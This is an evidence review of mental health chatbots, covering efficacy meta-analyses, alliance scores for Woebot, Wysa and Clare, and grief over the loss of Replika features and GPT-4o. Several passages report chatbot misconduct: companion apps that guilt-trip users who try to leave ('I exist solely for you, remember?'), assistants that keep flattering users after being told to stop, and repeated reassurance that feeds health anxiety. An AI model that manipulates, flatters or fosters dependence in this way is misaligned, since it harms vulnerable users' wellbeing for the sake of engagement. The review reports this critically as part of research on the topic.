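- Meinert and colleagues cite an earlier one that found an effect of 0.64 on depression.
- *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults, with about 5,900 participants, and found an effect of 0.35 on mental distress overall.
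- Sohn and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2026, pooled 39 trials and found effects of around 0.3.
- A JMIR review of 20 trials of generative AI, published in November 2026, found an effect of 0.21 on depression. When the reviewers used a stricter method of calculating the uncertainty, the data were compatible with no effect at all.

The results differ partly because the reviews measured different things. The review of young people combined depression and anxiety with sleep problems, eating disorders and other conditions, while the figure of 0.21 is for depression alone. The reviews also included different programs. Kuta and colleagues point out that a 2025 meta-analysis of young people contained only three studies of generative chatbots, so its average mostly describes older systems.

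The control group also matters, because a review with many waitlist trials will tend to report a larger average effect. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials with students, found comparison groups that ranged from waitlists and reading material to other chatbots. The programs lasted from about one week to 16 weeks. An average over such different trials is hard to apply to any particular one.

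Small trials with disappointing results may also go unpublished. The review of young people found statistical signs of this, but an attempt to correct for it barely changed the estimate.

The falling averages don't show that generative chatbots work less well than the older kind, because the reviews pooled different trials. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that generative chatbots may work better. Only trials that randomly assign people to one kind or the other could settle the question.

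The two 2026 estimates are also closer than they first appear, differing by only about half a point on the PHQ-9, which few patients would notice. The evidence doesn't yet rule out a true average effect of zero for generative chatbots, which matters more than the difference between the estimates.

Both estimates are close to the 0.27 that Karyotaki and colleagues found for self-guided internet CBT, so conversation does not seem to have made self-help much more effective on average so far. It may have helped people keep using it, since 61% of students were still using Kai in the last week of the course, while only 13% of REEACT patients finished their course. But the students had volunteered for the trial, and the REEACT patients were more depressed.

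The results for anxiety are less consistent. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found that depression consistently improved in the short term, while some trials found a benefit for anxiety and others did not. The Kai trial found a larger effect on anxiety than on depression when it compared the chatbot with group therapy, but anxiety was rising among the other students at the time.

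### How many language models have reached a clinical trial?

*Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots* (Hua et al., 2025) divides the testing of a chatbot into three stages. In bench testing, researchers check the chatbot's replies without involving patients, for example by giving it invented cases. In feasibility testing, people try it for a while and researchers see whether they can use it and want to. Efficacy testing is the only stage in which researchers measure whether it relieves symptoms.

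A review of 160 studies published from 2020 to 2024 found that language models accounted for 45% of the new studies in 2024, but only 16% of the language model studies tested efficacy. Most were still at the first stage of testing. A system can do well at that stage and fail later, because a reply that experts judge to be empathetic may still not reduce a patient's depression.

The situation has improved since then, as the 20 trials in the JMIR review show. But language models are harder to test than older programs because they keep changing. Woebot's decision tree stayed the same throughout the 2017 trial, so the results describe one fixed program. Kuta's participants used ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, between November 2024 and early 2025, and the results appeared in April 2026. By then, someone using ChatGPT for support could be using a model that the trial had not tested.

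## Can a person form a therapeutic alliance with a program?

People who use therapy chatbots often rate their relationship with the program about as highly as patients rate theirs with a therapist, as they did in the Therabot trial. Developers present these ratings as a sign that software can provide something that seemed to require a human. The ratings suggest that many people feel liked and respected within days of starting, but they are weaker evidence of a partnership and little evidence of whether the program deserves trust.

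### How much the alliance matters in human therapy

The therapeutic alliance combines agreement on goals and tasks with an emotional bond. Researchers care about it because patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, out of a maximum of 1. Only 2% of the results showed a negative correlation.

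The link between alliance and outcome is reliable but modest. Alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance also have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. The correlation also does not prove that the alliance helps patients improve, since patients who are already improving may think more highly of their therapist.

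Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.275, for therapy over the internet. But according to *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*, 15 of the 18 internet studies in that analysis looked at programs with human guidance, so patients could bond with the person who supported them. The correlation is therefore little evidence that an alliance works just as well when people use a program alone.

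### From relational agents to Woebot

Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005) introduced "relational agents", programs designed to build and maintain a social and emotional relationship with the user. One was Laura, an animated exercise advisor. Bickmore's Relational Agents Group explains that because a relationship extends over many conversations, these programs remember earlier ones and manage what the user expects of later ones.

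Bickmore and Picard tested their agent in a month-long controlled experiment with 101 people. Users liked and trusted it more than an equivalent advisor without the social skills. Designers could therefore raise trust by changing how an agent converses, without improving its exercise advice.

*Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based digital therapy, reports that therapists had less confidence in their ability to form an alliance over the internet. But clients of internet CBT rated the alliance at least as highly as clients who met their therapist in person.

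In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from 36,070 adults who had signed up in 2019 and 2020 for Woebot, an app that involves no therapist. Within five days of first using it, they rated 12 statements from the Working Alliance Inventory from 1 to 5, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". More than half screened positive for depression.

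Users gave Woebot an average of 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks, or 3.36 overall. In earlier studies, patients had given average bond scores of 4.0 in individual CBT and 3.8 in group CBT. Depression made almost no difference to the bond score, since even people with the highest possible score on a two-question depression screen gave Woebot 3.78.

The phrase "human-level bonds" applies only to the bond score. The task score, which measures how useful the activities seem, was only at the midpoint of the scale, although it seemed to predict outcome best in Horvath's small study. The comparison with human therapy is also rough, because Darcy and colleagues did not test the differences statistically and the patients in the earlier studies had answered after two to eight weeks of treatment.

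### Did more fluent replies strengthen the bond?

Woebot's replies in that study came from a script. If people bond with a program because it seems to understand them, a version that understands more should do better. In 2025, Campellone, Flom and colleagues published a trial of this, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. They randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a rule-based Woebot or a version with a language model for two weeks, without telling them which they had.

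| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Bond after 3 days (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond after 2 weeks (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Problems described correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Sessions per person | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The generative version was much better at summarizing what was troubling people. Both versions asked users to confirm the summary, much as Weizenbaum had recommended in 1967, and the researchers counted how often users accepted it. The rule-based version got the problem wrong about three times in ten, yet after two weeks its users felt just as strong a bond and were about equally satisfied.

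Neither version caused a serious adverse event. The researchers reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answering off-topic questions. They still objected to four replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed something in Spanish. The fourth, to a user who had said only that they felt hungover, suggested that drinking too much can mean having a good time and making memories.

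The trial used a language model cautiously. Software screened everything participants typed and checked every reply before they saw it, and both versions offered only a few exercises. Participants apparently couldn't tell the versions apart. When guessing which one they had, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group were correct. If everyone had to choose one or the other, this means about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version. The trial was too small to rule out a difference in bond of about a third of a point. It is better evidence that a language model can work safely within strict limits than that fluency makes no difference.

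However, the wider evidence points the same way. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, November 2026) reported on the JMIR review of 20 generative AI trials. Generative systems showed more empathy than rigid rule-based ones and kept users more engaged, but had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias. Another meta-analysis from the same month, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found no significant difference between generative and older chatbots in their effect on depression, though there was too little evidence to conclude that they were equally effective.

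### Can a program agree on goals?

The individual statements in the Woebot study make the averages easier to interpret. This table gives five of the 12, slightly reworded:

| Statement | Part | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot and I respect each other | Bond | 4.20 |
| I think Woebot likes me | Bond | 3.89 |
| We are working toward goals we both agreed on | Goals | 3.54 |
| We set the goals for this program together | Goals | 2.88 |
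| The sessions have made it clearer how I might change | Tasks | 2.53 |

People agreed most with the statement about mutual respect, although a scripted program can't respect anyone. They agreed least with the statement that the sessions had helped them see how to change. This was the only statement in the table that they could judge without considering Woebot's side of the relationship.

Users probably didn't believe that Woebot had feelings, because it presented itself as a robot, with robot friends, and mentioned its own limits. A user who agrees that "Woebot likes me" may mean that its messages are friendly, and "we agree on goals" may mean that the exercises suit what the user wants. These answers are reasonable, but they describe satisfaction with a product more than an agreement between two parties.

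Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reading in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. They tested a generative chatbot on 125 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Participants' alliance scores correlated at 0.81 with their ratings of the app's acceptability, so the two questionnaires shared about two-thirds of their variation. By comparison, the main alliance questionnaires for human therapy share less than half of their variation with one another, according to Flückiger and colleagues.

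Defenders of the scores can answer that an alliance has always depended on what the patient experiences. A patient who feels liked may benefit even if the therapist is privately bored. Darcy and colleagues accordingly asked whether users perceived an alliance. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2025 diary study, 18 of 26 participants described a strong or light emotional bond with at least one chatbot, so the feeling is not just a product of the questionnaire.

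This is a good defense of the bond scores. Someone who feels accepted may find it easier to talk or to come back the next day, whether or not anyone accepts them. The defense works less well for goals and tasks, because agreement in therapy affects what happens next. Flückiger and colleagues describe a session in which a client dismisses his thought diary as silly. The therapist asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it. The client turns out to fear what an honest look at his wilder younger self might do to his settled life, and he is unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. He and the therapist then consider taking smaller steps.

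A rule-based program can't renegotiate the work like this unless its designers foresaw the objection. A language model can change the plan when a user objects, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the new plan is better or just more agreeable. In human therapy, the therapist or an observer can also rate the alliance, which provides a check on the patient's impression. Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance was linked to outcome no matter who rated it. With a chatbot, researchers usually have only the user's answers.

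### First impressions and missing users

Woebot's chats lasted 5 to 10 minutes, so after a few days many people in the 2021 study had probably spent less than an hour with it. Flückiger and colleagues point out that a statement such as "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" may mean something different at the start of therapy than it does later, once the two have discussed painful subjects. They also describe an older theory by the psychoanalytic researcher Lester Luborsky, in which patients first come to believe that a warm therapist can help them and only later commit to the work. Woebot's high bond score and middling task score seem to fit the first of these stages.

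We also don't know what most of Woebot's new users thought of it. The 36,070 people who answered were about 20% of the 177,212 who had signed up during the study. Some of the others may have skipped the questions and kept using the app, but people who disliked Woebot on the first day had little reason to stay and rate it. A study of Wysa had a similar problem. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found an average bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 users with symptoms of depression or anxiety, but only 226 of them answered again three days later.

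Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people for longer. They studied Clare, a language-model chatbot that people can text or phone. Of 348 active users, only 53 were still using it and answering questionnaires after four weeks, and 21 after eight.

The people who kept using Clare had rated their alliance with it lower at the start than users did overall. The average score soon after people began was 3.76, but the 53 who stayed four weeks had started at 3.20, and the 21 who stayed eight weeks had started at 2.91. Some of those 53 sent many messages yet rated the alliance lower than people who sent few. The samples are small, but these results are a reason not to use alliance scores as a substitute for measuring whether people keep using a chatbot.

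Two other studies suggest that scores can stay high for weeks. One is *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pat, a chatbot that coaches parents of children with behavior problems. Pat's average score was 4.10 after both four and eight weeks, and 4.04 after twelve. But most parents answered only once, and nobody answered all three times, so the averages come mostly from different people. The parents also attended groups led by human therapists, who assigned Pat's lessons and may have made the parents value Pat more.

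Snipes, Dorner‑Ciossek and colleagues (2025) kept more of their participants in *Establishment and Maintenance of a Digital Therapeutic Alliance*. They gave an app to 50 people with schizophrenia, and 43 completed the study. The average alliance score was 5.36 out of 7 after three weeks and 5.48 after seven. This is the better evidence that a score can stay high after the novelty wears off. But participants could earn up to $735, and the app's first three weeks included lessons designed to build the alliance.

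### Do company authors make the scores look better?

Many of these studies come from the companies that make the programs. Everyone who wrote the Woebot studies worked for Woebot Health. The Wysa, Pat and schizophrenia studies each had authors from the company that made the product. Graupensperger and colleagues' study came from Spring Health, which was developing the chatbot they tested.

Company authorship alone doesn't seem to explain the high early scores. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin ran the study of Clare and did not share the research data with the company, yet Clare's early score of 3.76 was higher than Woebot's 3.36. Spring Health's own researchers also published unflattering results, with alliance scores barely above the midpoint after a week and fewer than half of participants agreeing that they liked interacting with the app.

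The choice of methods and headlines may matter more. Darcy and colleagues counted a bond score of 3.45 or more as high, a threshold they took from a trial of treatments for chronic tinnitus. People answered the questions in the chat with Woebot, so they were telling Woebot whether they thought it liked them. They may have been polite to it, as some of Slack's patients apparently were to his computer. An independent researcher could test this by asking half of the users the same questions on a separate website.

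Outsiders also can't easily check the results. Woebot Health did not share the data from the 2021 study, and anyone who wants the data from the 2025 trial needs the company's approval. Darcy and colleagues acknowledged that having the app's developers run the study was a limitation, and said research with independent investigators was under way.

### Do the scores predict improvement?

If people who report a stronger alliance with a program go on to improve more, the questionnaire measures something useful, even if "alliance" is the wrong name for it. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* summarizes the best evidence, a study by Meyer and colleagues of an internet program for depression that patients used alongside their usual treatment. Patients with higher alliance scores after three weeks improved more. This held after the researchers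 accounted for early improvement, so the result wasn't just due to people who already felt better giving higher ratings.

Studies of online therapy with a human therapist have produced mixed results on whether alliance predicts improvement. In *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome*, a study of trauma patients, a strong early alliance did not reliably predict improvement, possibly because nearly all the patients gave high ratings. *The Therapeutic Relationship in E-Therapy for Mental Health* describes a later study by Knaevelsrud and Maercker in which alliance accounted for 15% of the differences in trauma symptoms. But patients in that study rated the alliance at the end of treatment, when they already knew how well it had gone.

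There is little evidence on whether alliance with a chatbot is related to outcomes. The Kai trial found a fairly weak link, mediated by greater use. Among the 53 people still using Clare after four weeks, no correlation between alliance and symptoms was stronger than 0.20. With so few people, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly zero to 0.45, so this result doesn't contradict the figure from human therapy.

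Graupensperger and colleagues' results suggest that a developer trying to raise alliance scores might work on the wrong qualities. People whose first impression was that the chatbot understood their needs, was professional and gave personalized replies improved somewhat more over two weeks. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.29, about as strong as the link between alliance and outcome in human therapy. First impressions of trust, emotional safety and feeling heard had no reliable link with improvement, even though feeling heard was the strongest predictor of the alliance score a week later. The study had no control group and the researchers looked at many correlations, so the findings need testing in a larger trial.

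### High scores and deserved trust

Suppose a woman with an eating disorder asks a chatbot to help her plan smaller meals, and it does so kindly and in detail. She could honestly report that they agree on her goals, that the tasks are useful and that the chatbot cares about her, even though the plan could harm her. A good therapist would question the goal, and the woman's rating of the alliance might fall that week, so a higher score doesn't always mean better care.

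An alliance score is also a single judgment of the whole relationship, so it can't show which kinds of advice someone would take from the chatbot. In the Woebot trial, the bond didn't clearly depend on how often the program understood the problem. Most participants in Graupensperger and colleagues' study trusted the chatbot to respond appropriately, but only about 40% agreed that its replies had helped their mental health.

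The scores are still worth collecting, because developers can use them to find out whether a program puts people off, and perhaps to identify users who feel comfortable enough to talk about something painful. But users who feel close to a chatbot might also be more willing to follow its bad advice. To test this, researchers would need to give people both good and bad advice and see whether those with the strongest bond are worse at telling the two apart.

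## When do users become attached to a chatbot, and what does it do to them?

Attachment to a program is easier to see when a company changes it or shuts it down than in alliance questionnaires, which people answer while they still have the program. Some users grieve the loss, and the best-documented cases involve products not sold as therapy. In short trials, talking to a companion app relieves loneliness for a while, but no better than talking to a person. Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, though researchers haven't established that heavy use is the cause.

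### Four signs of attachment

Psychologists first used attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies the theory to companion apps and lists four signs of attachment: people want to stay close to the other party, feel distressed when separated from it, turn to it for comfort when upset, and draw enough confidence from it to get on with the rest of their lives.

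Heavy use alone shows only the first of these four signs. A woman who keeps ChatGPT open all day to draft invoices may be annoyed by an outage, but she won't feel that she has lost someone. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four, though he concedes that the evidence for the last is the most tentative.

### Replika without erotic role-play

Replika's maker marketed it as "The AI companion who cares", and about half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Until February 2023, subscribers could use it for erotic role-play. On February 3 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. When they tried to start it, the program replied "let's change the subject". On March 24 the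 company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written in January and February 2023. Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards, negative posts outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and in 40 of them the user was mourning what felt like the total loss of their Replika.

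Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose sharply, from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). They were still rare, and people in distress may have been more likely to post. Reddit moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The same team asked 101 Replika users how close they felt to various people and products. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they would mourn a pet at 75, their Replika at 64 and a favorite brand at 47. They expected losing their favorite app to disappoint them just as much as losing Replika, but they expected to mourn the app less. This suggests that their feelings for Replika go beyond a customer's disappointment. But both surveys recruited people from Replika's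 online communities, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

Researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The rating for a cold companion was 39 if users could go back to the old version. In a second experiment, which tested improvements, people mourned more when their companion became able to love hundreds of other users at once, even though they agreed that it had become more capable. They were upset because it no longer felt like the companion they knew.

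Dependence on Replika had already caused problems before 2023. Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 582 posts by users in a 2022 study. According to *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the study showed how emotional dependence harmed some users' mental health. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that these users found the app intimate, understanding and always present, and suffered when the company changed it. Some also felt that their Replika had needs of its own and that they had to meet them. Laestadius and colleagues chose posts about this subject, so their study shows what dependence can look like but not how many users experience it.

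### The end of Woebot and GPT-4o

Woebot Health closed its app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration. Users had rated their bond with Woebot highly within days of starting to use it, so the closure could have shown whether they were attached to it or merely liked it, but nobody seems to have published a study of how they reacted.

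We know much more about the loss of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that developers lost access that month too, and that users described the newer models as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

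Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% complained that its removal had disrupted the user's work. Some users had named their chatbot and believed it could exist only on GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments from Japan, including one from a user who had cried all morning.

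The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back should be counted as attached to it, because people were angry for more than one reason. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, about half demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. These 31 posts did not express more attachment than the rest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed a far larger set of posts and found that about 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

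Of the three products, only Woebot was built and sold to support mental health. Replika was sold as a companion and ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, yet their users described losing a partner, a friend or a substitute for a therapist. Therapists normally prepare clients for the end of treatment, but Replika's users got no warning, and some GPT-4o users complained that they had no chance to say goodbye.

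### Do companions relieve loneliness?

De Freitas and colleagues ran the first experiments to show that talking to a companion app makes people feel less lonely. The relief seems to come mainly from feeling heard. It returned each day over a week of use but did not build up from one day to the next, so it was temporary.

As with therapy chatbots, the result depends on what the comparison group does. The table gives results from the trials that De Freitas reviews:

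| Companion compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| Watching YouTube or journaling | Companion did better |
| Talking to a human stranger | About the same |
| No program, for six weeks | Companion did better |
| Daily word games, for 21 days | No difference |
| Daily texting with a randomly chosen person | Companion did worse |

In the 21-day trial, which had 183 participants, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companion apps are inherently addictive. In the trial with human texting partners, the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given those pairs an advantage. De Freitas co-wrote several of the studies he reviews, including the six-week trial, in which college students used a companion designed to improve wellbeing.

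*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on what happens when a model behaves more like a friend. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

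At first, people found the friendlier versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the friendlier versions were also sadder when the conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people increasingly wanted something they enjoyed less. Four weeks of conversations did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

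Six points is a small difference, and sadness at the end of a study is much milder than what some Replika users described. But this is good evidence that friendliness itself increases attachment, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Moderately friendly models produced the most attachment, while the most intense versions put people off.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

People often cite a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as evidence that ChatGPT makes its users lonely. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

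The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups. A third of them typed, a third spoke to a voice with a neutral manner and a third spoke to a more expressive one. Within each third, some got a personal question to discuss every day, some got an impersonal one and some could talk about anything.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. Since everyone used ChatGPT, we can't tell whether it caused either change. The season or the holidays could have caused them instead.

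By the end of the month-long study, participants who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers found this even after accounting for how lonely and sociable participants were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a breakup during the study, may have caused both the talking and the loneliness.

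The randomized part of the trial gives little support to the idea that extra time is itself harmful. People assigned the expressive voice talked to ChatGPT for about 40% longer each day than those who typed. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, the extra time was less than two minutes a day, and voice differs from text in other ways.

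People who discussed a personal question with ChatGPT each day ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on it, than people who chose their own subjects.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an accompanying study led by OpenAI, looked at ordinary use. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as affection or a request for support. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these heavy users rarely or never had emotional conversations, but a small group had them regularly, some in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be attached.

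In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of cause and effect by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. Software on their computers blocked more than 30 assistants.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect. At that size, about 54% of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not reliably improve. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

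Attachment probably doesn't explain this result, because only about 3% of the participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most people used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Even a question about a spreadsheet can give people an excuse to talk to someone, and they lose that excuse when they ask ChatGPT.

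Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had had an account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but people who used it for more hours a day did not. The trial suggests that ordinary use makes people slightly lonelier, but it doesn't support the claim that each extra hour makes things worse. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have expected to feel better.

The longest-running evidence on companion apps comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. Participants chose for themselves whether to use the app, and almost two-thirds did not take the second survey, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized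 trial would provide.

Loneliness also seems to lead people to use chatbots more, as it did among the students in the Kai trial. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier work in which people turned to companions because they were lonely and then drifted further from their offline relationships. The most plausible reading of all this evidence is that loneliness and chatbot use affect each other, and that the chatbot's effect on most people is small.

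### What makes a chatbot hard to leave

The simplest reason users become attached to a chatbot is probably that it is always available. It will answer at three in the morning for the fortieth time, when a friend might be asleep, bored or dealing with their own troubles. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months following 18 Americans who already used language models for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and moved on to personal matters without noticing. Some could not afford therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends.

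One man in the study had built a romantic partner on ChatGPT. He knew it was software, but his heart rate rose when he talked to it. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, he said the company had "lobotomized" it. He tried to recreate it on another service and got what he called a copy of a copy. When he cut back after months of heavy use, he noticed something like withdrawal.

His case suggests that memory matters, because months of shared history were part of what he lost. The experimental evidence is less clear. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, but these participants found it no more likeable or engaging than the others found theirs, perhaps because a month of short chats creates little worth remembering.

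Chatbots also mirror their users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, ChatGPT's replies to typed messages contained about as much self-disclosure as the messages themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why people who typed became more dependent than those who spoke. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study complained that their chatbot agreed with everything. They had told it to stop flattering them but had to keep correcting it, which is hardest to do when upset.

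Some features seem designed to keep people talking. De Freitas describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure when users tried to say goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In experiments, such messages made people stay longer. He argues that they exploit both the wish for comfort and the urge to care for someone in need, so a user who leaves feels guilty as well as alone. General-purpose assistants can be hard to leave too. One of Vecchione's participants told a chatbot to stop asking questions and was annoyed when it promised not to bother her, because it still had the last word.

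Such features may keep people using a product, but they don't prove that a company set out to create dependence. Follow-up questions are often useful, and a model may reply warmly because people rated warm replies highly during its training. The companion apps' messages are harder to defend, because making users feel guilty about saying goodbye does nothing for them.

### When reassurance keeps anxiety going

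A chatbot can reinforce panic attacks or health anxiety because it keeps giving reassurance after a friend would have tired of it. For example, a man who fears that his heart is failing might check his pulse, ask the chatbot whether it is normal and hear that it is. His fear drops, but he learns to rely on checking to feel safe, so he checks again the next time he is afraid. Cognitive behavioral therapists try to break this cycle by helping people tolerate the uncertainty.

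*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) describes how Pan, who has panic disorder, used ChatGPT over three years. He went through his own records and found 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. He used ChatGPT in 31 of them and is known to have contacted another person in 16.

In one episode he typed in a blood pressure reading and asked whether it was dangerous. ChatGPT reassured him, so he measured again and reported the new number. As he kept sending readings, ChatGPT began to ask why he was still measuring. He then admitted to taking more than 30 readings in half an hour, and ChatGPT told him to stop and follow his doctor's advice about when to measure. The conversation ended there, and the records don't show whether he stopped.

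The same chatbot could therefore both encourage the checking and try to interrupt it. Of the 792 replies about panic that Pan analyzed, 114 were mainly reassurance and 97 were mainly attempts to interrupt the checking. In this episode, ChatGPT warned him about the pattern only after he had revealed it, so someone who started a new conversation for each reading might never get that warning.

Pan's full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, and he called friends and family less often during them. ChatGPT's explanations may have helped, but he also had medication, a psychiatrist and monthly counseling. He is a researcher who studied and classified his own conversations, so his account can't show how often reassurance from a chatbot does harm. It does suggest that even an accurate, kind reply can be the wrong one to give once the chatbot has already given it many times.

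### How many young people use AI as a companion?

In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to De Freitas's summary, most had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. About 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. A third had taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of to another person, and 31% found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

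These figures mostly measure use, not attachment. A teenager who chats with an invented character a few times a month may do it only for fun. The teenagers were also surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether those who preferred AI for serious conversations already had fewer people to talk to.

Daily use is a better guide than occasional use to how many people might be attached, and it is much less common. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Most of these users had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app, so rules that cover only companion apps would miss much of this use.

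### Is attachment a harm or part of being helped?

Kirk and colleagues worry that attachment gives users a reason to come back whether or not the chatbot is doing them any good. They point out that the early excitement also fades in a good human relationship, but the relationship brings lasting benefits as it deepens. Their participants became more attached to the chatbot without any such gain. Attachment also exposes users to the decisions of a company that owes them very little. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who fears that people attached to a model may oppose withdrawing it even when there are good reasons to do so.

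People normally become attached to whoever comforts them, including therapists. De Freitas thinks society should not try to prevent attachment to AI, because it can be beneficial. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They can't know what would have happened otherwise, but their reports deserve to be taken seriously. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees also got comfort from language models, while setting clear limits on how they used them.

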